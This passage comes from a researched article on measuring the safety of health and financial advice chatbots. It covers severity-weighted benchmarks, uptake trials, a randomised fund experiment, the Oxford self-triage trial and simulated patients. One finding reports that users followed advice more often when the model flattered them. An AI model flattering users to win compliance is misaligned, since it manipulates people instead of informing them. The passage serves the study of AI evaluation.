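| 3 severe | 72 | 24 |

The cap stops one disastrous answer from dominating a model's average, but 24 mild errors still count as much as one severe error. Severe errors after the first also don't change an answer's score. That would make sense if readers always acted on the whole answer and could be injured only once, but they follow some recommendations and ignore others. If readers act on each recommendation 40% of the time, independently, 40% will follow a single dangerous recommendation and 78% will follow at least one of three.

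The July 2026 version drops the cap and uses a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that experts rated appropriate, and errors of commission lower it. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended, and omissions lower it. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low:

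F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose experts rate the possible errors in advising the man with chest pain. They rate omitting emergency care as severe (24 points), omitting an explanation of the warning signs as moderate (8) and omitting a question about medicines as mild (1). They also rate advice to wait at home as a severe error of commission (24). The three appropriate actions total 33 points.

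| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, but does not refer | 100% | 9/33 = 27% | 43% | 58% |
| "Call an ambulance now" | 100% | 24/33 = 73% | 84% | 58% |
| Explains, and advises waiting | 9/33 = 27% | 27% | 27% | 8% |

Severity weighting breaks the tie in favour of the reply that could save the man's life, but this depends on what else is in the rubric. If the rubric had two additional moderate actions, the appropriate actions would be worth 49 points in total. A reply that covered everything except the referral would get 25 points, and "Call an ambulance now" would get 24. Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases with a potentially severe error, a measure in which good advice elsewhere in the answer can't offset the error.

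### What NOHARM found

In the first version, the worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Models' safety scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.64 with two general benchmarks. Squaring those figures suggests that general ability accounted for roughly 40% of the differences in safety. Moderately cautious models were the safest. Very cautious models left out things that patients needed, and the least cautious ones recommended too many things that could hurt patients.

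For the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. In the main comparison of 20 models and the four tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that among the general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest share, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at almost one in four.

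The clinical tools did better than the general models as a group. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports a figure of 2.9% for the company's own tool, LiSA, along with the top F1 score, 86.15%. According to Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, Doximity's tool did better than OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the head of OpenEvidence objected that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. But the four clinical tools did not differ significantly in their rates of severe error, so these results are a poor reason for choosing one over another.

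The tools outscored general models on NOHARM, but Vishwanath and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies tested different models and only some of the same tools. NOHARM rewards a complete management plan, while the clinicians in the Vishwanath study also rated clarity. Each ranking could be right for its own task, so a hospital looking for the safer product would still have to decide which task is closer to its own.

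The benchmark is also smaller than its 1,100 tasks suggest. The tasks are 100 original cases plus ten variants of each, with details changed that should not affect the advice, although Lazarus describes them all as real cases. A model's results on variants of the same case are similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered data, the tasks therefore carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. Every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

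For comparison, the researchers scored a reply that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. This baseline is easy to beat, because a doctor had already decided that each patient's problem was worth a specialist's time. Without an AI model, the doctor would presumably do something, even if only wait for the specialist.

A reply that does nothing omits every needed action, so the 37% figure also implies that in the other 63% of cases there was no single omission that all three physicians considered severe. This makes Llama 4 Maverick's 24.5% look worse than it does at first. If four-fifths of the cases in that 24.5% involved an omission, the model left out something critical in about 20 of the 37 cases in every hundred where a critical omission was possible.

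### Why most of the errors are omissions

Omissions made up 76.6% of the harmful errors in NOHARM's first version and more than 80% of the severe ones in the current version. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to detect omissions, has a similar pattern. On a severity scale that starts at zero, six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for harm by omission, and four of them averaged below 0.5 for harm by commission. Llama 4 Maverick was again the worst, at 2.28. (The lowest figure, 0.79, belongs to Anthropic's Opus, and an Opus model did the grading.)

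These results reflect both how models behave and how evaluators count omissions. NOHARM's AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but Wu and colleagues found it very strict. It often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Prompts that asked for a complete plan raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model infers the expected scope of its answer.

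The kind of error also depends on the task. In the cancer study by Zhang and colleagues, explicit errors were the main problem when models had to state how far the disease had spread, at 48.2%. Omissions were more common in planning the initial tests (33.4%) and the follow-up after treatment (30.4%). Naming a stage requires a single answer, which can be wrong, while a plan has many items that a model can leave out.

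An omission and an error of commission with the same weight may not be equally dangerous in practice. A doctor who reads a plan that omits a test may well order the test anyway, as she would have without the AI model, but a recommendation for the wrong drug may lead her to prescribe something she wouldn't otherwise have considered. NOHARM weights the two errors alike because it assumes that the doctor relies on the advice as a complete plan. That assumption fits a patient at home better, since someone who doesn't know that a test exists can't make up for its omission.

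Reducing omissions may also cause other errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave models detailed, checklist-like prompts, the models made better decisions, but they also made more claims that the patient's record did not support and broke more safety requirements. A developer who looked only at omissions would have counted this as progress.

### When equal weights do just as well

Severity weights take a lot of expert time and may not be worth it. The statistician Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that when several measures all point in the right direction, adding them up with equal weights usually predicts an outcome almost as well as using the best possible weights. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed supporting evidence that simple sums of relevant measures had predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges had. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing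 what to look at but bad at combining it.

The reason is that two weighted sums of the same items tend to be highly correlated. If criteria vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between an equally weighted total and a weighted one is:

correlation = average weight ÷ √(average of the squared weights)

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) uses a seven-part rubric in which numerical accuracy and medical safety each count 1.25 times as much as the other parts. The formula gives a correlation of 0.994 between this weighted score and an equally weighted one. When the researchers tried equal weights, the gap between two systems barely changed, from 0.103 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 2. They record critical failures separately so that high scores on other parts can't offset them.

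When equal numbers of criteria have weights of 1, 8 and 24, the correlation falls to 0.75, so larger differences between weights can change which answers rank higher. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an AI model compared criteria in pairs to decide which were more important. The resulting weights improved on equal weights by up to 5.79% at identifying which of two answers was preferred. This test measured agreement with preferences, and a reader may prefer an answer that would hurt them. The paper also warns that in healthcare the model may not know enough to judge which criteria are important.

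The case for equal weights is weakest for rare and grave errors. Suppose a rubric has nine ordinary criteria, each of which answers fail half the time, and one grave error that appears in 1% of answers and causes all the injuries. The grave error contributes almost nothing to the variation in an equally weighted total, and its correlation with that total is 0.07. The total would be fine for ranking these answers by general quality but nearly useless for finding the dangerous ones. Giving the grave error 24 times the weight of each other criterion raises the correlation to 0.85.

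Giving severe errors heavy weights makes the score less precise, because these errors are often rare. If a model makes a grave error in 1% of cases and researchers test it on 100, there is a 37% chance that they will see none and a 26% chance that they will see two or more. Two equally dangerous models could easily get very different scores by chance. Weighting makes the score depend on the right errors, but researchers then need many more cases to measure it accurately.

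### Where the weights come from

Ideally, a weight would reflect how likely an error is to injure someone who acts on it and how bad the injury would be. Wu and colleagues instead chose NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24 so that small changes to them would barely affect the ranking of models. They tried many combinations and took the lowest set whose ranking reached a correlation of 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring sets, which means that about 97.5% of pairs of models kept their order. That stability is not evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

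Weights also imply a policy on when to send people to hospital. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks models on whether they flag seriously ill patients in 900 synthetic cases. A model loses 7 points for each seriously ill patient it misses and 1 point for each patient with a benign condition it flags. At that ratio, a model scores best by referring anyone whose chance of serious illness is above one in eight, since a one-in-eight chance of losing 7 points equals a seven-in-eight chance of losing 1. A ratio of 99 to 1 would lower the threshold to one in a hundred and send many more healthy people to emergency departments. Choosing the right ratio takes more than medical knowledge.

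A heavy weight also magnifies any mistake in the severity ratings, whether they come from experts or a dataset. MedSafe-Dx originally used a dataset that gave every patient with the same condition the same severity, however ill each patient was. When Cortico Health Technologies checked the results against the medical literature, it judged that about two-thirds of the penalised answers were safe. It has since corrected or removed the disputed cases. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on the current version, 73.5 out of 100, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra and three other models is within the margin of error.

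Llama 4 Maverick came second on an early version of that leaderboard, although it has the worst results in both NOHARM and *IatroBench*. The faulty severity labels may explain some of the contradiction. A model could also be good at deciding who needs urgent attention but bad at listing everything a specialist would do. In either case, a high rank on one severity-weighted safety benchmark did not predict a high rank on another.

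### No test yet against patients' outcomes

NOHARM measures potential harm as experts judge it, and nobody has yet tested its scores against what happened to patients. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates describe the rubric and the selected cases and should not be read as rates of real-world events. Klaus and MacCarthy go beyond this when they write that GPT-5.5's healthcare responses have the potential for severe harm almost one time in ten. That figure, 8.9%, comes from difficult questions that doctors sent to specialists, and the rate is unlikely to be the same for members of the public asking about a cough.

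The July 2026 version includes a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote better management plans with AI assistance. But the researchers scored those plans with the same rubric, so the study can't show whether the rubric is right about harm. If the specialists overestimated the danger of skipping a test, they would have marked down both the AI models and the physicians for skipping it.

Hospital records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could have specialists rate the possible actions in a large set of past consultations without knowing the outcomes, then compare patients who went without an action rated 9 with those who went without one rated 7. They would have to adjust for how ill the patients were, since doctors are more likely to take urgent action for the sickest. If patients who went without the action rated 9 did no worse after that adjustment, there would be little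 reason to give that omission 24 times the weight of the other.

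## Do people follow the advice, and does better advice lead to better decisions?

A severity rating estimates the harm an error would cause if someone acted on it. The number of injuries also depends on uptake, the share of people who act on the advice. Even an error-prone model would do little damage if readers followed its good advice and ignored the bad. If they followed all of it, a rubric that counted the right errors would predict harm fairly well. Researchers have studied whether people follow advice by asking them weeks later what they did, and by giving people a problem to solve with a chatbot and checking what they decided.

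### How many people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025 with 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. A control group, about a ninth of the sample, chatted with it about a hobby. Around 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to answer questions about what they had done.

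Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed suggestions about their hobby. People who had talked about health were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the advice than people who had talked about careers.

The researchers also gave the model personal details about some participants, which raised uptake from 73.6% to 77.7% without changing how often the model produced harmful advice. The effect is small, but Luettgau and colleagues expect larger effects from commercial chatbots that remember months of conversation.

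How often people followed the advice hardly depended on the stakes. An AI grader estimated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was, and more than 60% of people followed it even in the highest categories. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. Whether that is a fault depends on how good the advice is. The man with chest pain should follow advice to call an ambulance at least as readily as a tip about watercolours, and the trial showed no sign that harmful advice was more common when the stakes were high.

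These figures probably overstate how often people followed the advice. They are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A conversation could also contain several suggestions, so someone who answered "yes" may not have followed the important one.

The trial had its own expert rubric for harm. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote scales from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful) and rated thousands of sample answers. The raters agreed poorly (kappa 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject). The researchers excluded the least reliable raters and the most disputed answers, then trained a small AI model on the rest to screen every message. They later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received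 at least one of these.

But the screening model replaced those messages before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show whether people follow advice that experts consider harmful. Even if people had seen the messages, the trial was probably too small to detect the resulting harm. In every group, about 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. If all 22 people had seen the harmful messages and deteriorated because of them, the overall rate of worsening would have risen by about one percentage point. With roughly 240 people in the control group at follow-up, a comparison with that group has a margin of error of more than three points.

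The researchers found no lasting benefit from the advice. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of hobby advice. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better.

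### Do people follow good advice more than bad advice?

High uptake is dangerous only to the extent that people follow bad advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers notice when medical advice is bad. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where patients put questions to doctors. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Then 96 lay readers each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI model had written them.

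| Lay readers' ratings | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers a little higher than the inaccurate ones. But their willingness to follow the advice differed by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the differences in willingness between the three kinds of answer were not statistically significant.

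The experiment may exaggerate how gullible readers are. An answer could count as inaccurate even if three physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of the answers labelled inaccurate were not clearly wrong. Participants were also imagining somebody else's illness. The comparison with doctors is weaker still, because the doctors' answers were brief forum replies, at least one of them full of spelling mistakes. Readers found the doctors' answers the hardest to understand, which may be why they trusted them least.

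Legal advice produced a similar preference. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The paper suggests that they may have mistaken complex language for quality, although it did not test this. In the medical experiment, however, readers put more trust in the answers they found easier to understand. So probably no single feature of style makes advice persuasive in every field.

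In the UK trial, participants rated the advice straight after the conversation. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable it was did not predict whether they later followed it. Perceived quality may still matter, because the same analysis included people's stated intention to follow the advice, which strongly predicted whether they did. Someone who thinks advice is good will usually intend to follow it, so the intention would absorb most of the effect of perceived quality. People were more likely to follow surprising advice. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them.

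In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. If citations make both right and wrong answers more convincing, a rubric that rewards citing sources could lead people to follow more of a model's bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

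### A trial that assigned good and bad advice at random

People's stated intentions are a weak guide to what they do with money at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), 2,300 people chose between two virtual index funds that tracked the same index, and their payment depended partly on the experiment's outcome. One fund charged a lower fee for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end.

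The problem has a right answer, but not an obvious one. Suppose, with invented fees, that fund A charges 2 per purchase and 10% at the end, and fund B charges 6 per purchase and 4% at the end. For someone who invests 100 each time:

- fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.90 = 88.2
- fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.96 = 90.2

The market then multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so B is better whether prices rise or fall. For someone who invests only 30 each time, the amounts are 25.2 for A and 23.0 for B, so A is better.

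A random draw decided which fund an adviser would promote. The adviser was either GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, or another participant who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted fund. In one version, the researchers presented GPT-5 mini as belonging to a bank with a financial interest in the choice. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
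|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Because the draw made good and bad advice equally likely to reach any investor, these figures show how far decisions depend on the quality of the advice. If the neutral chatbot recommended the better fund in a share *q* of conversations, the expected result would be:

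share of investors choosing the better fund = 34.4% + 52.8% × *q*

Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 90% would therefore raise the share of good choices by about 5 percentage points. With a chatbot that was right 55% of the time, investors would choose about as well as they would without advice, and with a less accurate one they would choose worse. The calculation assumes that a chatbot is as convincing when it recommends the worse fund by mistake as when it is instructed to promote that fund.

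The bad advice did the most damage among the investors who were most likely to choose well without advice. Among investors for whom the fund with the lower final percentage was better, 87.7% chose correctly alone, but only 48.4% did after the neutral chatbot promoted the other fund. Among the rest, 28.1% chose correctly alone and 74.4% did with good advice from the same chatbot. The investors who did well alone were on average more financially literate, though some may have picked the lower percentage fee out of habit.

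It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. It exchanged about as many messages as they did and gave clear recommendations about as often. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive the transcripts were, and its ratings accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, and AI graders may favour arguments like their own.

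Other trials confirm that a chatbot built to improve people's thinking can do so. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes a chatbot that corrected users' financial misconceptions, with a lasting effect on their beliefs. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced scenarios that commonly bias people's decisions, such as having already put money into a plan. AI advice could reduce these biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on whether the advice appeared automatically, appeared after a click or encouraged people to reflect.

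### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

In the fund experiment, the chatbot had one recommendation to convey, but people with symptoms have to describe them, answer questions and make sense of several possibilities. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested whether chatbots help with this. Raman and colleagues later reanalysed the trial to separate task assumptions from outcome assumptions.

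Three doctors wrote ten vignettes, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions someone in each situation should consider.

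Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two vignettes and imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

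| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Average number of relevant conditions in participants' answers (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

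On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's figure as 47%, so people did better without the chatbots. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities, which the doctors had marked as red flags.

People's decisions about what to do bear more directly on harm than their beliefs about what condition they have, and the chatbots made no clear difference to those decisions. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Some wrong choices were less dangerous than others, such as going to hospital unnecessarily, but every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Participants using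 GPT-4o tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, which would be safer, but Bean and colleagues did not count the difference as significant.

In a lay summary, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is a fair description of how well participants identified conditions. For choosing a course of action, the trial supports only the weaker conclusion that the chatbots didn't help.

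Participants' impressions of the chatbots did not reflect how much the chatbots had helped them. GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though their decisions were no better.

### Where the information was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below the models' 94.9%. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. Raman and colleagues found a similar split, although they divided the steps differently.

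Part of the early loss came from users' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette, and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with symptoms of gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

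In one example, two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistent response to very similar messages, but the sudden onset was an important difference, and a good doctor would have asked the first person about it.

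Finance has the same problem. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Choukhmane, Akuzawa, Lin and de Silva had 1,000 people write prompts to an AI financial adviser, then simulated how people would fare over their working lives. The advice was generally sensible, but Greubel and colleagues note in their review of the study that outcomes depended on the questions people asked as well as on the advice.

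The models in the Oxford trial also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. One conversation included part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, which would not help a patient in Britain. People can misunderstand good advice, but some users in the trial also corrected the model after an error.

The later loss came from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been relevant, so their own judgement added very little.

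This suggests one way a higher rubric score could lead to worse decisions. Rubrics usually reward completeness, so an answer that lists six possible conditions may meet more criteria than one that lists two. A doctor can rule out the unlikely ones, but a lay reader who chooses hardly better than chance has more wrong options to pick from. The Oxford trial did not vary the number of suggestions, so we don't know whether shorter lists would have helped.

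Even if users had passed on every detail and followed every recommendation, they would have chosen the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, because the models themselves were often wrong. More accurate models could therefore have helped users decide what to do, but the models had little room to improve at naming a relevant condition.

### Did exam scores predict how well people did?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They used MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the vignettes. For each of the 30 combinations of three models and ten vignettes, they compared the model's score on the questions for that vignette with the results of the people who had used the model on it.

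The models' exam scores exceeded users' success rate at naming a relevant condition in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so a model's exam score on a topic barely helped predict whether its users would do well on that topic.

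Some of this may be noise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so a single answer changed that score by 17 points. Each user result came from about 60 responses, which gives a margin of error of up to 13 points. Like unreliable grading, this noise makes a real relationship look weaker, but it is too small to explain a gap between 80% and 20%.

The comparison also doesn't show whether people make better decisions with a higher-scoring model, which is what a developer would most like to know. Topics differ in ways unrelated to the model. For example, most people can recognise a cold without help, but few know the signs of a blood clot in the lung. To test whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers would need results from many models on the same topics, and the trial had only three. Its limited evidence is discouraging. GPT-4o working alone chose the right course of action 16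 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

### How far the result applies to rubrics

A rubric can test whether a model asks for missing information, which an exam question can't do because it supplies all the relevant facts and requires one answer from a list. For example, the criterion "asks whether the headache came on suddenly" would have penalised the reply that advised a patient with a brain bleed to lie down. So a rubric might predict users' decisions better than MedQA did.

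Other evidence also suggests that multiple-choice formats distort results. A widely reported study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave that study's 60 vignettes to six leading models in four formats with the same information, including the original structured prompt, a rewrite in a patient's words, and a version of the rewrite that required the model to choose a category. The format affected how often the models appeared to fail. The paper does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem, and it had no human users, but it gives a reason not to assume that rubrics fail as predictors just because exam scores do.

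A rubric would still miss much of what went wrong in Oxford. Graders see the reply and can judge whether it is clear, but they don't see which of its suggestions the reader remembers. And most of HealthBench's conversations came from AI models, which may describe symptoms more completely than people do. (Bean and colleagues also tried AI models in place of their participants, and these simulated patients did better than the real ones.)

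Researchers could use the Oxford data to test directly whether rubric scores predict people's decisions. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations, 1,800 of which involved a chatbot, along with each participant's decision. Doctors could write a rubric for each of the ten vignettes and grade the models' replies without seeing what the participants chose. The rubric would have some predictive validity if people who received higher-scoring replies to the same vignette more often chose the right course of action. The graders would have to account for what each person had told the model, since a user who describes symptoms well is likely to get a better reply and also to make a better decision.

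### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford participants used models that are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. Models in 2024 could already name a relevant condition almost every time, so any improvement in users' results on that measure would have to come from models asking better questions and giving clearer answers, which the trial does not rule out.

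In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors responds to the objection that the models were outdated by citing studies that found similar problems in newer versions. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* offers some support from tests without users. It compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, with ten attempts at each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. But o1-mini dates from 2024, and several generations have followed the models tested. The study also can't show whether newer models have become better at getting information from patients, because each vignette supplied the facts.

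A trial in China is designed to fill part of this gap. According to Veeva's registry entry, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants first guess what is wrong without help and then use either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine. Recording the first guess lets the researchers see who changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the Oxford trial, someone who gave a wrong final answer might have been misled by the chatbot or might have ignored it.

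The finance experiment is a better guide to how current models can affect a decision, and it found both a large benefit and a large harm. It doesn't contradict the Oxford result, because the models had different tasks. The researchers told GPT-5 mini which of two options to argue for, while the Oxford models had to work out the answer from what people told them, and then often offered more than one. Together, the trials suggest that better advice improves decisions when the user can tell what the model is recommending. If so, a criterion such as "makes one clear recommendation about what to do next" may matter more for harm than many criteria about medical content.

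Neither trial involved people with their own health or savings at risk. Bean and colleagues used vignettes to protect participants, and paid them £2.25 each. A person who is actually in pain has more reason to read carefully and can answer questions the vignette doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse on breathing in. But doctors had written the participants a description that included the important symptoms. The man with chest pain has to decide for himself what to mention, and he may leave out his aching arm if he thinks it's a strained muscle.

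## Can simulated users replace human testers?

To test whether a chatbot would ask the man with chest pain about his arm, someone has to play the man and not mention it. Recruiting people to do this takes time, and nobody can ethically ask people in a suicidal crisis to test a chatbot that might fail them. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, which are AI models instructed to play the person asking for advice.

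The simulated user receives a case description that the chatbot can't see. The two exchange messages until the simulated user has the information it needs or the conversation reaches a length limit. A grader then either applies a rubric to the conversation or checks the simulated user's final decision against the right answer. Some researchers also grade the simulated user. *VeriSim* (2026), for example, uses a questionnaire to check whether the simulated patient mentioned a symptom that isn't in the case.

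### The simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It had ten conversations with each of the three chatbots about each of the ten vignettes, 300 in all, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

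The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% and 34.5% for people. The simulated patients did about as well on the course of action as the chatbots did alone (56.3%). A developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that talking to a patient did not reduce the chatbots' accuracy on that question.

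The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and vignette, they got the course of action right all ten times or wrong all ten times. If ten people each had a 43% chance of choosing correctly, they would all succeed or all fail only about 0.4% of the time. Repeating a simulated conversation therefore added little, and the 300 conversations provided not much more evidence about other medical problems than 30 would have.

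Bean and colleagues then tested whether the simulation predicted which vignettes people would find hard. For each chatbot, they plotted people's success on each vignette against the simulated patients' success and fitted a straight line.

| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
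| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slope is how many percentage points people's success rises for each extra point of simulated success. If the simulation matched people exactly, the slope would be 1. With a slope of 0.33, people do only 33 points better on a vignette that simulated patients always get right than on one that simulated patients always get wrong. With a slope of zero, the simulated result doesn't help predict the human result.

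A simulation can rank the vignettes well and still have a low slope. Suppose 25% of people succeed on each of five hard vignettes and 58% on each of five easy ones, while simulated patients score 0% and 100%. The simulation would separate hard from easy perfectly, but the slope would be (58 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.33. If the margins in the table are ordinary 95% intervals, the slopes for the course of action imply correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. So for the course of action, the simulated patients may have been somewhat useful for identifying the situations that people handle badly, but they were a poor guide to how many people would go wrong. They were not useful for either purpose when the task was to name conditions.

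### Why simulated users are easier to help

Newer models may not play patients better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike when they played customers. In the study, 451 people and 31 AI models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, with the same AI agent serving them all. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On an index of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

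The simulated customers were too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. Similarly, a simulated patient with chest pain would probably mention his arm symptoms in the first message. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, but the Oxford result is consistent with them.

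*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones, so developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each. The simulations were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

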